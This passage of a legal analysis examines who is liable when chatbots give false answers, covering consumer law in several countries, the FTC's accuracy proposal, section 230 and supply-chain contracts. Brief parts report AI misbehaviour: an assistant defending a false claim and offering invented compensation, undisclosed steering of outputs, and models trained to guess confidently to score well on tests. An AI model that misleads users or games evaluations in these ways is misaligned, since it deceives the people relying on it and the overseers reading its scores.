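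No court has tested the theory that omitting a warning is an unfair practice. The lawyers' network GALA notes that the authority's decisions on DeepSeek and ScaleUp do not bind other AI companies, though they show fairly clearly what the authority expects. BDK Advokati adds that the EU's AI Act would not have required either company to warn users about hallucinations, so any such duty would come from general consumer law.

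### One false refund answer and four notices

The shop's chatbot promised the sofa customer a 60-day refund that the terms rule out. How much a warning about AI mistakes would help the shop depends on where the warning appears and what it says.

A firm may state in its terms of use that chatbot answers may be wrong and that customers should not rely on them. A warning there can't affect how a customer understands an answer if she never opens the terms. The FTC and Consumer Affairs Victoria both say that small print does not cure a misleading statement, and the Italian authority objected to a similar placement on DeepSeek's site.

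The customer has probably seen the permanent line under the chat box that says "AI can make mistakes." It applies equally to every answer the chatbot gives, so it gives her no reason to doubt any particular one. Suppose the chatbot is wrong once in 500 answers, the rate the careful retailer found in its tests. A customer who takes the warning completely seriously should still be 99.8% sure that she has 60 days. If the sofa costs $2,000 and she would lose all of it, her expected loss from not checking is $4, so reading the terms is hardly worth her time.

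If a chatbot is wrong once in 20 answers and a wrong answer would lose the customer $2,000, her expected loss is $100 and a sensible customer would check. But the warning that AI makes mistakes is the same for a more accurate chatbot, so she can't tell from it whether checking is worthwhile. To make the warning useful, the shop would have to tell customers that its chatbot is bad, and few shops would do that. The shop also invites her to ask the chatbot about returns, and the answer she gets is specific and confident. If the chatbot says she has 60 days to return an item, she will reasonably take that as the shop's rule and the warning as a formality.

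Placing a warning beside the answer changes little if the warning is still general, like DeepSeek's notice on sensitive subjects, which states only that AI generated the answer and that the user should check it. A more specific notice, such as "Custom orders often cannot be returned. Check the terms before you order", gives the customer a reason to doubt this particular answer, so the exchange as a whole may no longer convey that she has a right of return. The better results for tailored warnings in the experiments support this. But a shop whose system can recognise the topic and attach that notice could usually have shown the correct rule instead.

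Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct policy, and the airline still lost its case. A link makes checking easier, and Blanchard and colleagues report that cited sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers in an experiment. But a link can also make a wrong answer look well founded, and they found no research on whether customers see sources and disclaimers as signs of credibility or as sales tactics. A link helps the firm much more if the text beside it says that the policy prevails over the chat.

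Hardly any court has ruled on notices attached to generated answers, so the table is a forecast from the general rules.

| Rule | Clause in the terms | Line under the chat box | Specific notice beside the answer | Link to the correct policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, section 18 | None | Little | May prevent a breach | Little, but if she read the policy before ordering she may be unable to prove loss |
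| EU directive and UK Act | None | Little | May prevent a breach | Little, because it is no defence that she could have checked |
| US, section 5 | None | Little | May prevent a breach if clear and prominent | Little |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Little | Some, on whether she relied reasonably | Much | Some, though not enough in *Moffatt* |
| Italian authority's duty to disclose that an assistant errs | Not enough | Accepted | Accepted as an addition | Accepted as an addition, where it led to terms in Italian |

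Disclaimers sometimes succeed. In *Butcher*, an Australian case, an estate agent's brochure included a diagram that wrongly showed a swimming pool as lying within the property. Small print stated that the agent had gathered the information from others and could not guarantee it. The agent won, partly because the disclaimer helped buyers see that the agent was only passing on what the seller had supplied. A shop cannot claim to be passing on someone else's information when its chatbot describes the shop's own returns policy, but it can when the chatbot merely repeats a manufacturer's claim.

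### Why Italy asks for warnings that Hamm would discount

The Italian authority made warnings binding on three companies, while the Hamm court gave no weight to what consumers supposedly know about AI errors. A firm might argue that if a regulator considers warnings important enough to insist on, they should protect the firms that display them.

The Italian authority and the Hamm court both thought consumers can trust AI too much. The authority was concerned that people choose a chatbot in the mistaken belief that it is fully reliable, and the court found that many people trust a machine's answer more than a human's. Mistral and Aesthetify had both argued that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. If that were right, Italian users would have needed no notice and German patients would have discounted the false titles.

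How useful a general warning about AI mistakes is depends on what the consumer needs to know. Someone deciding whether to use DeepSeek needs to know how reliable it is, and the warning gives her that information. A patient choosing a clinic needs to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and she cannot learn that from the warning. Similarly, a bank has to warn customers that investments can lose value, but nobody thinks this allows it to misstate its fees.

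AGCM called DeepSeek's permanent notice effective because of its wording, language and visibility, and considered the information measures sufficient even without the technical ones. It did not test whether the notice changed how users behaved, and the experiments suggest that many would not behave differently. The notice may still satisfy a duty to inform, since that duty does not guarantee that people will act on the information.

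The Italian theory applies less directly to a shop, because the sofa customer did not choose the shop's chatbot over a rival's. Only the part about later decisions applies to her. A shop in the EU would still be prudent to display the permanent warning, which costs almost nothing and removes one possible complaint.

The Hamm court's finding about consumers may also become outdated. As such notices spread, a firm could eventually produce a survey showing that most customers know that chatbots err, which would answer the court's statement that no such general experience exists. The firm would still have to explain why a customer who knows this should have disbelieved the 60 days.

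## False answers from general-purpose assistants

The Italian competition authority obtained warnings from DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI, but it never held any of them responsible for a particular false answer. It is much harder to hold the developer of a general-purpose assistant responsible for one than a shop. Suppose the sofa customer asks an assistant on her phone instead of using the shop's chat window, and it tells her that the shop takes back custom sofas within 60 days. She believes the same false sentence and loses the same money, but the assistant's developer sells no sofas, has no returns policy for them and earns nothing from her order.

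The developer makes its own statements about how good the assistant is, mainly in advertising. Misleading-conduct law covers those as it covers claims about any other product.

### Advertised accuracy

DoNotPay, an American company that offered legal help by chatbot, called its service "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a lawyer's. An FTC order in January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, tell past subscribers about the service's limits and stop claiming that it performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests put its accuracy on general text at 53%, and issued an order against the company in August 2025.

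The FTC went further in 2024, when it acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate a detailed customer review from a few words. The agency alleged that the reviews contained details the user had never supplied, and its order barred Rytr from offering the feature. The complaint concerned the text itself, not any exaggeration of what the tool could do. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chairman, dissented. In December 2025 the FTC reopened and set aside the order, finding that the complaint had not met the requirements of the FTC Act and that the order burdened AI innovation. Even *Rytr* would have been an imperfect precedent for the sofa customer, because Rytr's users knew that the reviews were invented and only their readers were deceived.

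Three American advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), think the FTC should limit itself to advertising. In their view, section 5 covers what a company tells people about its product but not the content of an expressive product.

Developers of general-purpose assistants rarely make definite promises that the FTC could challenge as misleading. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which studies regulation from an economic standpoint, examined the terms and policies of six assistants and found warnings about errors in all of them. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%". xAI markets its assistant Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", but warns users in its terms not to rely on the output as truth. ICLE regards the slogan as puffery and expects the specific warnings to outweigh general claims of accuracy.

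ICLE relies too heavily on terms that few users open. But the slogans are so vague that there is little for a warning to correct. If a developer advertised that its assistant gives one wrong answer in 100, when it actually gives ten, that would be a false factual claim, and section 5, section 18 and the European directive would all clearly apply. Developers therefore have a legal reason to keep their praise general.

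### Answers about other people's business

When the assistant invents the shop's returns policy, the developer can reply that the answer is the product itself, not a claim about it. On this view, a false answer is a defect in quality, like a wrong train time in a guidebook. A subscriber whose assistant errs too often may have a claim under the rules on the quality of services, but that claim depends on what she paid for and was entitled to expect. Those rules do not make the developer liable for each false sentence as a misleading statement.

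European law supports the developer to some extent. The directive covers practices directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. In 2013 the CJEU held that it did not apply to a German newspaper publisher that had printed paid articles without marking them as advertising, because the articles promoted the advertisers' products and not the newspaper. A developer whose assistant misstates a furniture shop's policy is even further from promoting its own product. The sofa customer could argue that the developer supplied her with the false sentence as part of its service, and no court appears to have decided this question. The UK's 2024 Act gives her a better chance because it also covers conduct relating to another trader's product.

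Australia's section 18 has no list of subjects, does not require the false statement to concern the speaker's own goods, and applies without fault. But section 19 exempts an "information provider", a person who carries on a business of providing information, when it publishes material in the course of that business. The exemption does not cover advertisements or some material that the provider publishes for a supplier. Parliament meant to protect newspapers and broadcasters from section 18 claims over errors in their reporting. A developer could argue that providing information is its business. The customer could reply that a private answer to one person is not a "publication", and that a newspaper, unlike a chatbot, has editors who read the copy. A similar exemption applies to several other prohibitions, including section 29, so a court's answer would also determine whether regulators can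 seek penalties under them.

The exemption does not help the developer when the assistant describes the developer's own service. If a subscriber asks how to cancel and the assistant gives the wrong notice period, the developer is in the same position as the furniture shop. The developer is also exposed if sellers pay it for recommendations. A user told that a sofa is her best match could then argue that payment influenced the choice, as the ACCC argued against Trivago.

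### The Hangzhou ruling on an invented campus

In June 2025 a Chinese user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose assistant about a university. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that he was helping a sibling apply. The assistant described a campus that does not exist, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, although Li reports that it gave the wrong location for the main campus. It kept to its answer when Liang objected. Once he presented proof, it stated that it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its information was wrong, and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

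The court dismissed the claim in December 2025 and has not published the full judgment. Neither side appealed. The most detailed account in English is by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026).

The user's simplest argument was that the developer owed him the money because its assistant had promised it. The judges rejected this for three reasons. An AI system is not a legal person in Chinese law, so it cannot make a binding promise of its own. The promise was not the developer's either, because the assistant was not its agent or messenger, and nothing showed that the developer had set up the program to convey an intention to pay compensation. Finally, the user could not reasonably rely on such a statement, because the output of generative AI is so unpredictable.

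A furniture shop could not rely on all of this reasoning, because it installs its chatbot to tell customers about its terms. That is close to using a program as a messenger, which the Hangzhou court found had not happened in its case. The Hangzhou judges also viewed reliance differently from the Hamm court, which found no general experience that consumers distrust chatbot answers. The facts explain part of the difference. Patients have good reason to expect a clinic's chatbot to know who its specialists are, whereas an assistant that suddenly offers 100,000 yuan in the middle of an argument is hardly believable. Still, some people take such offers seriously. Sixth Tone describes a Chinese security guard to whom an AI offered 100,000 yuan for his poetry, with a date for signing the contract, but the deal never took place.

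On the false information itself, the court applied ordinary liability for fault under China's Civil Code rather than strict liability for defective products. The judges reasoned that generative AI is a service because it has no standard, stable quality that anyone could inspect, and that strict liability would burden developers and hold back innovation. They do not appear to have considered a general rule against misleading consumers, such as Australia's, under which even careful firms can be liable. The ruling therefore shows how a court treated a tort claim, but doesn't settle how Chinese consumer law would treat the same answer.

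The judges then asked whether the developer had been careless, and held that its duty of care depends on the subject. A developer must strictly review output for toxic or illegal content. The court found no duty to guarantee that other content is accurate, because no developer can check every answer on every subject. But a developer must tell users about the assistant's limits in conspicuous notices, and add explicit warnings when a question touches on personal safety or property. It must also use the industry's standard technical measures, so that the assistant reaches the market's average level of reliability. The court expects more of developers when an assistant provides medical advice, counselling or emotional companionship.

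The developer passed because it had displayed notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, completed the security filings that China requires, and shown that it used several layers of safeguards. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, describes recent Chinese rulings as strict on illegal content and transparency, and "pragmatic on accuracy".

The user would have lost in any case, because the court found that the false information had not affected any of his decisions. If his sibling had applied to the wrong place or missed a deadline, whether the developer had taken enough care would have mattered far more. King & Wood Mallesons note that the ruling leaves open what a developer owes when a hallucination causes real harm, particularly to children or other vulnerable users.

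In May 2025, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI on similar grounds in a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described Walters as accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon recognised the story as false and never published it. The judge found that a reasonable reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown what a careful developer would have done differently, and that he had suffered no loss.

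### The average assistant

The Hangzhou court's "average market level" seems measurable, but the evidence the court accepted included no error rate. China's security filings mainly concern unlawful content, and a developer can have many safeguards and still produce an unreliable assistant.

*AA-Omniscience*, a test by Artificial Analysis, uses difficult factual questions to measure how often a model answers wrongly, rather than declining to answer, when it does not have the right answer. In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

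These rates greatly affect how often users are misled. Two assistants might each know the answers to 50 of 100 difficult questions. If one guesses on 59% of the rest, it gives about 30 false answers and admits ignorance about 20 times. If the other guesses on 4%, it gives 2 false answers and admits ignorance 48 times. Although both know the same amount, about 37% of the first assistant's definite answers are false, compared with about 4% of the second's.

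The four rates average 31%, but no model's rate is close to that average. A court could ask whether it was careless to offer the two models that guess most often. OpenAI could object that guessing is only one measure, that Artificial Analysis ranked an OpenAI model second in overall ability in the same month, and that most users ask easier questions than these. A claimant in China would also need figures for the Chinese market. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* compared how well models control hallucinations and found the DeepSeek series relatively weak, which would give a court there a starting point.

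A deeper flaw in using an average as the standard of care is that some assistants will always fall below it, however good they all become, while if every developer tolerates a high error rate, none of them is careless. In 1932, an American court faced this problem in a case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they carried no working radios. Few tugs had radios then, but the court held the owners responsible because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Applied to assistants, that reasoning would direct attention to the 4%. If one leading developer can train a model to indicate when it lacks an answer, a claimant can ask why another did not, and what it would have cost.

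### The FTC's proposal on deliberate steering

Under the FTC's proposal of July 2026, a firm's intention would matter far more than its chatbot's error rate. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to explain when section 5 overrides state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The two commissioners voted for the proposal, and the FTC (2026) took comments until 31 July.

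Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's theory that a company deceives consumers if it secretly trains its system to pursue an aim other than accuracy, because AI companies lead consumers to expect the most accurate answer the technology allows. The FTC's example is a developer that distorts answers to factual questions in order to correct what it sees as historical injustices. The developer can avoid liability by disclosing the aim prominently and persistently enough to change what users expect. A clause in the terms of service is not enough.

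The theory excuses honest technical errors, so the FTC would have no case against the developer over the assistant's false answer about the sofa unless the developer had advertised an error rate lower than the true one.

The guessing rates show that the line between steering and error is less clear than the FTC assumes, because a model's tendency to guess depends partly on how its developer trained it. A developer might reward confident answers because users like them, or because they raise the model's scores on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. The assistant's false answers would then result from an undisclosed choice to pursue something other than accuracy. The FTC is mainly worried about ideology, but Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, describes the theory as covering undisclosed "ideological or other objectives". Read broadly, the proposal would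 cover some hallucinations, though an enforcer would need internal training records to prove such a case.

The FTC's theory depends on what consumers expect, and its critics focus on that point. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data to show those expectations, although it requires companies to substantiate their own claims. They also doubt that "accuracy" means anything for a language model as a whole. A single fact can be right or wrong, but a model selects from countless possible answers, as a search engine selects from pages, and every developer shapes that selection through training.

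The three groups also argue that the FTC would enforce the policy selectively. Grok once began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The groups consider this the kind of steering the proposal describes, but know of no FTC investigation into it. They would rather have companies publish the standing instructions they give their models. These instructions already exist and would reveal at least some steering without anyone having to judge which answers are true.

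### Whether the proposal overrides state law

The FTC claims that section 5 overrides any state law that would require an AI company to deceive its customers, and gives Colorado's AI law as its main example. Under that law, revised in May 2026, a developer can share liability when a customer uses its system to make discriminatory decisions in areas such as jobs, housing or loans. The FTC fears that developers will quietly distort their systems' answers to reduce this risk.

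EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) use the FTC's own deception test to argue against the agency. Under the FTC's 1983 statement, deception depends on what a reasonable consumer expects. Such a consumer expects companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination, so an output that a company has adjusted to comply would match her expectations. The argument is persuasive where the state law is well known or repeats older civil rights law, but weaker where the law imposes a technical duty that consumers have not heard of.

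EPIC also argues that only Congress can override state AI laws, and that Congress has considered a ban but failed to pass one. ICLE reaches much the same conclusion from a different political starting point. It would prefer a single federal policy to a patchwork of state rules, but knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with section 5 as well. Federal and state consumer laws have operated side by side for decades, and the Supreme Court case the FTC relies on concerned natural gas, where a detailed federal scheme applied. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite a 2010 case in which a federal appeals court threw out an order against the internet provider Comcast because the communications regulator had based it on principles from a policy statement, without a sufficient basis in statute.

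These objections are strong, and even if the FTC won, the consequences for chatbots would be small. A state law that forbids a business to mislead customers does not require anyone to deceive them, so it would survive, as would Utah's rule against blaming the AI.

The Federal Register still listed the FTC document as a proposal at the end of August 2026, and no final version is known. If adopted, the document would set out how the agency intends to enforce section 5. The law firm BCLP describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance, so courts would remain free to read the statute differently.

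### Intermediaries and section 230

Online companies have long avoided liability for what their users post. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act protects a host that stores information at a user's request, as long as it does not know that the material is illegal or removes it promptly after finding out. A developer might argue that its assistant also merely passes on what others have written.

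A company's claim to section 230 protection is weak when its model invented the answer, because the section does not protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. In the sofa example, the customer typed a question and the web may have supplied some furniture shops' policies, but the model composed the sentence about 60 days, and no one else had ever made that statement about that shop. Senator Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote section 230, have both said that it does not cover generative AI. OpenAI did not rely on it against Walters, and no American appeals court is known to have settled the question.

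The section 230 defence gets stronger as the assistant writes less of the answer itself. If it quotes a stranger's blog accurately and names the author, section 230 might well protect the developer even when the blog is wrong. NOVA AI could argue that its answers come from the companies whose chatbots it gives access to. A typical assistant falls between quoting and writing its own answer, since it rewrites several sources into one. A court would have to decide whether the falsehood came from the sources or from the rewriting.

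Chinese courts have borrowed from the law on online platforms without granting AI platforms full immunity. In copyright cases about the television character Ultraman, they found generative AI platforms liable for helping users to infringe. Ivy Liang explains that the platforms had let users upload Ultraman pictures to train models that then produced lookalikes. She says such a platform risks liability if it profits and fails to take reasonable measures, such as filters and a complaints procedure. This standard resembles the duty of care that Aesthetify asked the Hamm court to apply.

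### Free speech

American developers have a second defence in the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare the FTC's proposal to a rule requiring newspapers that claim to report the truth to either change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer that satisfies an agency. They argue that a developer makes editorial choices when it selects training data and decides how a model should respond. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that social media platforms express themselves by selecting and arranging other people's posts. ICLE adds that several federal courts have treated search results as protected speech.

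Falsehood alone does not remove First Amendment protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished people for lying about military medals, and refused to recognise a general exception for false statements. ICLE concludes that the FTC could hardly treat an inaccurate answer as an injury in itself. It expects competition to discipline developers, and points out that Google quickly revised its chatbot after public criticism of its false, ideologically charged output. Millions of people could see those errors, but a false answer about one shop's returns policy reaches one person, who may never find out that it was false.

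In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's claim that a companion chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Even if other courts hold that such output is speech, the First Amendment allows claims such as fraud and defamation, and rules against false advertising. It does not protect a furniture shop's false statement about its own refunds, because that is commercial speech, which loses protection when it misleads.

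The defences also conflict. To use section 230, a developer has to present the answer as someone else's information, but to claim editorial freedom, it has to present the answer as the result of its own judgement, which is close to conceding the attribution at issue in Aesthetify. American procedure allows a defendant to argue both, but a judge may notice the inconsistency. Developers can partly avoid this problem by relying on their users' right to receive information, which does not depend on whose speech the answer is.

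### AI summaries in search results

Search engines now show generated answers above their links, so a person can receive a hallucination without choosing to use an assistant. German courts have dealt with several disputes over generated answers, mostly brought so far by businesses or organisations the answers were about.

In the Berlin perfume case, the court refused to treat a search engine's AI summaries as the search engine's own use of a trade mark. In September 2025 the Regional Court of Frankfurt heard a medical association's competition-law claim over Google's AI summary about surgical penis lengthening. The association argued that Google was using its dominant position to show false information to people who might otherwise have visited doctors' websites. The court accepted that a false summary could unlawfully hinder other businesses, but rejected the claim because it found that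 the summary, read as a whole, was not wrong.

That same month the Regional Court of Hamburg ordered xAI to stop spreading a false statement by Grok. The assistant had written on the social network X that Campact, a campaigning organisation, received taxpayers' money, although it is funded by donations. The court treated the statement as xAI's own. Grok was posting publicly, under its own name, on a network owned by the same group, and it named no other source. A search summary that cites its sources looks less like the operator's own assertion, which may explain why the Berlin judges treated such summaries as only a new format for search results.

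The Hamburg plaintiff could sue because the false statement was about it and the law protects an organisation's reputation. The Frankfurt plaintiff represented doctors who feared losing patients. A reader who booked an operation because of a false summary would need a different basis for her claim. Under the UWG she would have to show that the operator was at fault and that the summary was directly connected with selling something, which is difficult when the search is free and the operator sells no operations. She would have a much better case if the summary recommended a clinic that had paid to appear in it.

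## Who bears the cost among shop, chatbot vendor and model developer

Search engine operators mostly build their own summaries, but a furniture shop usually rents its chatbot from a vendor, which pays a developer for the model. If the chatbot's false answer leaves a customer with a $2,000 sofa she doesn't want, she can often recover the loss from the shop. It is much less certain how much of that loss the shop can recover from the vendor or developer.

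### Why the customer's claim lands on the shop

| Parties | Contract between them | What one told the other |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and vendor | Paid access to the model | How well the model performs |
| Vendor and shop | Subscription to the chatbot | What the chatbot can do |
| Shop and customer | Sale of the sofa | That she had 60 days to return it |
| Customer and vendor or developer | None | Normally nothing |

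The customer doesn't need a contract to sue under section 18, so in principle she could sue the vendor. But she would have to show that the vendor misled her, and the false answer reached her under the shop's name. The vendor's position is close to Google's in the 2013 High Court case, because both supply technology that another business uses to address its customers. That would change if the vendor put its name on the chat window and promised verified answers. Australian law also makes anyone knowingly involved in another firm's breach liable, but a vendor that never read the conversation would lack the necessary knowledge.

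German law reaches the same result by a different route. Under section 8(2) of the UWG, the clinic in the Hamm case was responsible for the contractor that built its chatbot. In its fallback reasoning, the court also attributed the contractor's lack of foresight to the clinic. A firm therefore can't excuse itself by saying that only its contractor understood how language models fail. But section 8(2) deals with injunctions, not with who finally pays. The consumer association did not sue the contractor, and the court had no reason to consider whether the clinic could recover the €260 and its legal costs from the contractor.

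In the UK, the CMA also holds the deployer responsible when a third party supplied the AI. The law firm Cripps, in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), concludes that firms need to test a system thoroughly before buying it and protect themselves in the contract.

### The chatbot that costs $1,000 a month

The Australian Treasury thinks a small firm may have protection even if its contract gives it none. In its example, a small business pays a large supplier $1,000 a month for an off-the-shelf chatbot for round-the-clock customer support. The chatbot misleads some customers, and the small business is liable for that. But the small business is also a consumer, and Australia's consumer guarantees, which set minimum standards for goods and services, cover business purchases under $100,000. One guarantee is that a service must be fit for its purpose. If the malfunction that misled the customers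 breached this guarantee, the small business can obtain a remedy from the supplier.

Few small firms elsewhere have this protection. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the equivalent EU rules do not generally cover business purchases, so a German shop would rely mainly on its contract with the vendor and on general contract law.

The Treasury's example does not explain how to apply the $100,000 limit to a subscription. At $1,000 a month, the firm would take more than eight years to spend that much. But if a court counted the whole price of a fixed-term contract, a three-year contract would reach the limit at about $2,800 a month, and a one-year contract at about $8,300. Above the limit, the guarantees apply only to things that people commonly buy for personal or household use. Households don't buy support chatbots, so a medium-sized retailer could easily lack the guarantees.

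### When a chatbot that makes mistakes is still fit for its purpose

The small business is liable for every misleading answer, but the vendor is liable under this guarantee only if the service was unfit. The Treasury's word "malfunction" fits a chatbot that crashes better than one that hallucinates, because a language model produces plausible false sentences the same way it produces true ones.

Under the statute, a service need only be reasonably fit for the purpose the buyer made known, and the guarantee does not apply if it was unreasonable for the buyer to rely on the supplier's skill. A shop cannot reasonably expect a chatbot to make no errors. The careful retailer whose tests found 4 errors in 2,000 answers could expect around 20 wrong answers a year, but a court would be unlikely to find its chatbot unfit, so the retailer would pay for those errors itself.

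The vendor is in a worse position if the errors follow a pattern, for example if its search program regularly misses exclusion clauses or the chatbot keeps discussing refunds after the shop has instructed it not to. Either fault would defeat the shop's purpose in buying the service. If the shop uploaded an outdated returns page and the chatbot repeated it accurately, the loss should stay with the shop.

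A shop can also rely on the guarantee that the vendor provides the service with due care and skill. But it has to prove that the vendor was careless, even though its own customers did not have to prove that the shop was careless under section 18. It might do so by showing that the vendor did nothing after other shops reported the missed clauses.

The shop doesn't have to find the technical cause of the chatbot's error. According to the Treasury, a buyer who relies on a consumer guarantee only has to show that a malfunction occurred, although a buyer who claims compensation in court must also prove that the malfunction caused the loss. A screenshot of one false answer may not be enough to show that the service was unfit. The vendor probably holds the records that would reveal a pattern of errors, so the shop should secure access to them when it signs the contract.

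The contract could also define "fit". The shop and the vendor might agree on 1,000 test questions about returns, prices and delivery, of which the chatbot may get at most 2 wrong. The law firm Clayton Utz similarly recommends in *Fitness for purpose in a different sense* (Atfield, Corsaro and Judge, 2025) that businesses document who is responsible for each aspect of an AI product and how they share the risk. A retail chain can negotiate such terms, but a small shop that subscribes online usually has to accept the vendor's.

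### What the vendor's terms can take away

Suppose the vendor's standard terms contain three clauses. The first warns that answers may be wrong and requires the shop to check them. The second excludes all liability for claims by the shop's customers. The third requires the shop to reimburse the vendor if a customer sues the vendor.

The exclusion clause fails if the shop's purchase is under the $100,000 limit, because the Australian Consumer Law voids terms that exclude the consumer guarantees. But for services that people don't ordinarily buy for household use, the statute lets a supplier limit its liability to providing the service again or paying the cost of doing so. A better-drafted clause could cut the shop's claim to perhaps another month of the chatbot, worth $1,000. If 20 misled customers had each recovered $300 from the shop, the shop would still be $5,000 out of pocket.

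Some respondents to the Treasury's review doubted that supplying an AI service again is an appropriate remedy when the fault may lie in the underlying algorithm. The resupplied chatbot would presumably make the same kinds of mistakes. The shop can avoid the limit on the vendor's liability by showing that it would not be fair or reasonable for the vendor to rely on it, and the shop's weak bargaining position would help. The Treasury's example does not mention the limit, so it makes the small firm's protection look stronger than it may be.

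Separate rules on unfair terms apply to standard-form contracts with small businesses. A term is unfair if it causes a significant imbalance between the parties, is not reasonably necessary to protect the legitimate interests of the party it favours, and would cause the other party significant detriment. Courts can impose substantial penalties for such terms.

On that test, the warning that answers may be wrong would probably survive, since it is true. The duty to check them is more doubtful, because the shop could not check live answers overnight and still offer the round-the-clock service that the vendor sold. The reimbursement clause looks the most vulnerable, because it could make the shop pay for faults that only the vendor could have prevented. The vendor has a legitimate interest in limiting its liability, since it may serve thousands of shops for a modest fee. A cap at one year's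 fees, $12,000 in the example, would be easier to defend and would cover the shop's $6,000.

These are predictions, since no court appears to have ruled on such terms. The Treasury's consultation did little to clarify the question, because the main complaints about unfair terms came from the arts sector and were about contracts that let AI companies train models on creators' work.

The vendor's sales material may help the shop more than the contract does. Section 18 protects businesses as well as consumers, so if a vendor falsely advertises that its chatbot "answers only from your own documents", it is liable to the shop for any loss the statement causes. The $100,000 limit does not apply to claims under section 18, and Australian courts have long refused to let a contract simply exclude the section. However, vendors can avoid this liability by keeping their promises vague.

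### How little reaches the model developer

If the shop recovers from the vendor, the vendor may try to recover its loss from the developer, but it has less statutory help. A vendor with many customers probably pays more than $100,000 for access to the model, which would put it outside the guarantees. It would then have to rely on its contract and any promises the developer has made.

Developers promise little about accuracy, and all those whose terms ICLE examined warn of errors. A vendor that builds on such a model can hardly argue that a wrong answer alone shows the model is defective.

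The developer therefore bears little of the cost, although guessing rates differ widely among the leading models, which suggests that the developer has a large influence on how often its model invents an answer. But the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know the shop's returns policy, and it sells the same model for writing fiction. The vendor can choose a more cautious model, and the shop can insist that the chatbot answer questions about returns with a fixed text. Leaving the loss with the vendor and the shop makes sense where they could have prevented the error cheaply, but it makes less sense for a small shop that has no say in which model its vendor uses.

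### Whether a chatbot is a good or a service

Australian law offers one more way to pass costs up the supply chain, but only for goods. If a shop gives a customer a remedy for a faulty toaster and the manufacturer was at fault, the manufacturer has to reimburse the shop. The manufacturer cannot contract out of this duty, but it can limit the amount for goods that people don't ordinarily buy for household use. If a support chatbot were a good, a vendor that had compensated a shop might be able to claim reimbursement from a manufacturer further up the chain.

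The statute defines goods to include computer software. In a 2016 case against Valve, an online games company, the Federal Court of Australia held that software supplied digitally is a good, but data that a computer cannot execute may not be. That distinction is hard to apply to a language model, which consists largely of numbers that separate software uses to calculate its answers. The ruling also concerned software that customers received, whereas the shop in the Treasury's example only gets access to a system on the vendor's servers, which the Treasury calls a service.

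Many products combine goods and services. The law treats each transaction as a whole, so a security camera sold with online storage is most likely a good. A chatbot bundled with a till or a tablet could also be a good.

Even if the chatbot is a good, it may be unclear who manufactured it. The statute's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who "grows, extracts, produces, processes or assembles goods". The Treasury compares an AI system to a caravan, which one firm assembles from other firms' components. By that analogy, the vendor could be the chatbot's manufacturer and the developer the supplier of a part. If the maker has no place of business in Australia, the importer counts as the manufacturer, so a small Australian reseller might be liable for a chatbot that a foreign company built.

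The Treasury suggested two amendments to reduce the uncertainty. One would add digital products, or a similar class of software, to the list of goods, and the other would expressly include their makers in the definition of a manufacturer. It rejected a separate category like the UK's "digital content" because courts would then have to sort mixed products into three categories instead of two. Neither amendment would change the sofa customer's claim under section 18. Their effect on the shop and the vendor would depend largely on whether "digital products" included software that runs only on the supplier's servers.

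### Stalled definitions and stronger penalties

Neither amendment has made visible progress. In the Australian Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), the government called the proposals minor and promised to consult the states and territories and make the changes "when appropriate". The Australian Treasury's *Consumer Affairs Ministers renew commitment to protecting consumers* (2025) lists the priorities for 2026 that consumer ministers agreed on a few weeks later, and the amendments are not among them. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, published in July 2026, concentrates on other consumer risks, such as AI agents that buy on people's behalf and prices that retailers set by monitoring individual shoppers. The question may still return, since the Singapore newspaper Tamil Murasu reported in November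 2026 that Australia was updating its competition laws for AI and acting to protect consumers.

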